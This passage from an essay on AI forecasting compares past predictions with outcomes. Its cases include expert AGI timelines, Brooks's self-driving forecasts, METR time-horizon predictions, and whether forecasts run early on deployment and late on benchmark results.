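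Forecast dates have mostly moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that dates for questions like those on Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about five. They find the shift more convincing because several independent methods show it. But forecasters read the same news and often one another's forecasts, so their methods are less independent than they look. The Forecasting Research Institute had not asked its panel this AGI question before, so its results can't yet show whether the panel's date is moving earlier or later.

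### Questions about adoption and social effects

The institute has asked twice about AI's effect on society, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), level 8 is a technology of the century (such as electricity), and level 9 is a technology of the millennium (such as agriculture). In 2026 the experts gave a 70% chance that AI would reach level 8 or higher by 2040. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, and the public's hardly changed.

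This scale comes closer to measuring integration than a test score does, but it is vague. Two people could agree on every fact about the economy of 2040 and still disagree about whether AI matters as much as electricity.

In answer to an earlier, more concrete question, the same panel estimated what share of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered by AI. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the quarter of experts with the highest forecasts said 50%, and the quarter with the lowest said 10%. Forecasters can check these answers against sales records, but they will still have to decide whether AI or a chemist using it discovered each drug.

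Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found in May 2026 that 18% of American adults thought AI already heavily influenced their daily routine. Another 45% expected it to within five years, and 16% thought it would never affect them significantly. If these expectations are right, AI will heavily influence most Americans' routines by 2031, decades before the researchers' date for full automation. Both forecasts could be right, because AI can influence someone's routine without being able to do their job.

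None of these questions asks when AI will be a routine part of how most firms or institutions work.

### The record of dated predictions

For their 2012 study, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier ones that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. The latest date from surveyed researchers, 18 years after the survey, falls in the same range. That is a reason for caution, but the date has been getting closer since 2016 rather than staying about 20 years away.

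Self-driving cars provide a clearer test, because many of the deadlines have passed. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 predictions that executives made around 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had come true. He chose the predictions to illustrate hype, so they don't show how accurate executives are in general. Still, the failure of all 18 is strong evidence that companies badly underestimated the difficulty of self-driving.

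Brooks has reviewed his own predictions every January since he made them in 2018. He thinks they have held up well but were a little too optimistic overall. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. These are easier to get right than ordinary forecasts because they come true even if the event never happens.

Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025, he acknowledged that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He doesn't count it, because the cars need help from remote staff when they get stuck and are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop.

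His objection has some merit. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dead traffic lights, but they sent staff so many requests for confirmation that some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. By then, however, passengers had been able to ride with nobody at the wheel for well over a year. The 2032 forecast was therefore too late for when people could use driverless taxis, though Brooks may yet be right about cars that need no human help.

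Driverless taxis have also spread slowly, much as he expected. He predicted that they would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. Waymo operated in five cities at the end of 2025 and planned to add five more in 2026.

Brooks was too optimistic about delivery robots. He had thought that from 2025 a laboratory might demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house, and that from 2028 companies might deploy such robots. He reports that nobody has demonstrated one, and he no longer expects any to be in use this decade.

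Recent forecasts of test results have tended to be wrong in the other direction. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the length of the longest software task, on METR's measure, that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best result at the time was an hour and a half. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. With more than seven months left in the year, models had already made most of the gain that the experts expected. Task lengths have continued to grow since, so these forecasts were almost certainly too low.

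Some forecasts in the 2023 survey of researchers also look too late, although they are harder to check. Respondents expected that AI would not be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper for 19 years, until 2042. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that within three years an automated system had produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Workshops have lower standards than the conferences themselves, so this suggests, but doesn't prove, that the forecast was too late.

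The jobs that respondents named as among the last machines could take over were most often in computing and mathematics. By November 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had written more than 90% of the code it was adding to its software (*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). Respondents may have overestimated how hard their own work is to automate, but writing code is only part of a programmer's job, so they haven't been proved wrong about the whole occupation.

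### Are forecasts too early on deployment and too late on tests?

The executives' forecasts and the time-horizon forecasts suggest that people predict too early a date for deployment and too late a date for test results. Hinton's prediction about radiologists and the early forecasts for Go also fit this pattern.

This pattern has exceptions in both directions. Many of the failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected were about capability and gave dates that were too early. In the AI Futures Project's scenario for 2025, measurable progress was faster than it turned out to be. Brooks's deployment date for driverless taxis was too late, at least from a passenger's point of view, and few people foresaw how quickly ChatGPT would gain users. A narrower version of the pattern is more convincing. Since about 2020, forecasters have often underestimated progress on well-defined tests, while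 people who expected AI to take over safety-critical or physical work within a few years have mostly been wrong.

Even this narrower pattern may partly reflect who made the forecasts. The executives were selling self-driving cars and had a reason to promise early dates. The people who underestimated test results were mostly academics and independent forecasters, who had nothing to sell. Brooks, who also had no cars to sell, made much better deployment forecasts than the executives did.

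To separate the two explanations, researchers need the same people to forecast both test scores and real use, and must then wait for the results. Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few forecasts whose outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could help, because it asks the same experts about time horizons and about outcomes such as drug sales. The median expert expects models to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, but the forecast for drug sales can't be checked until after 2040.
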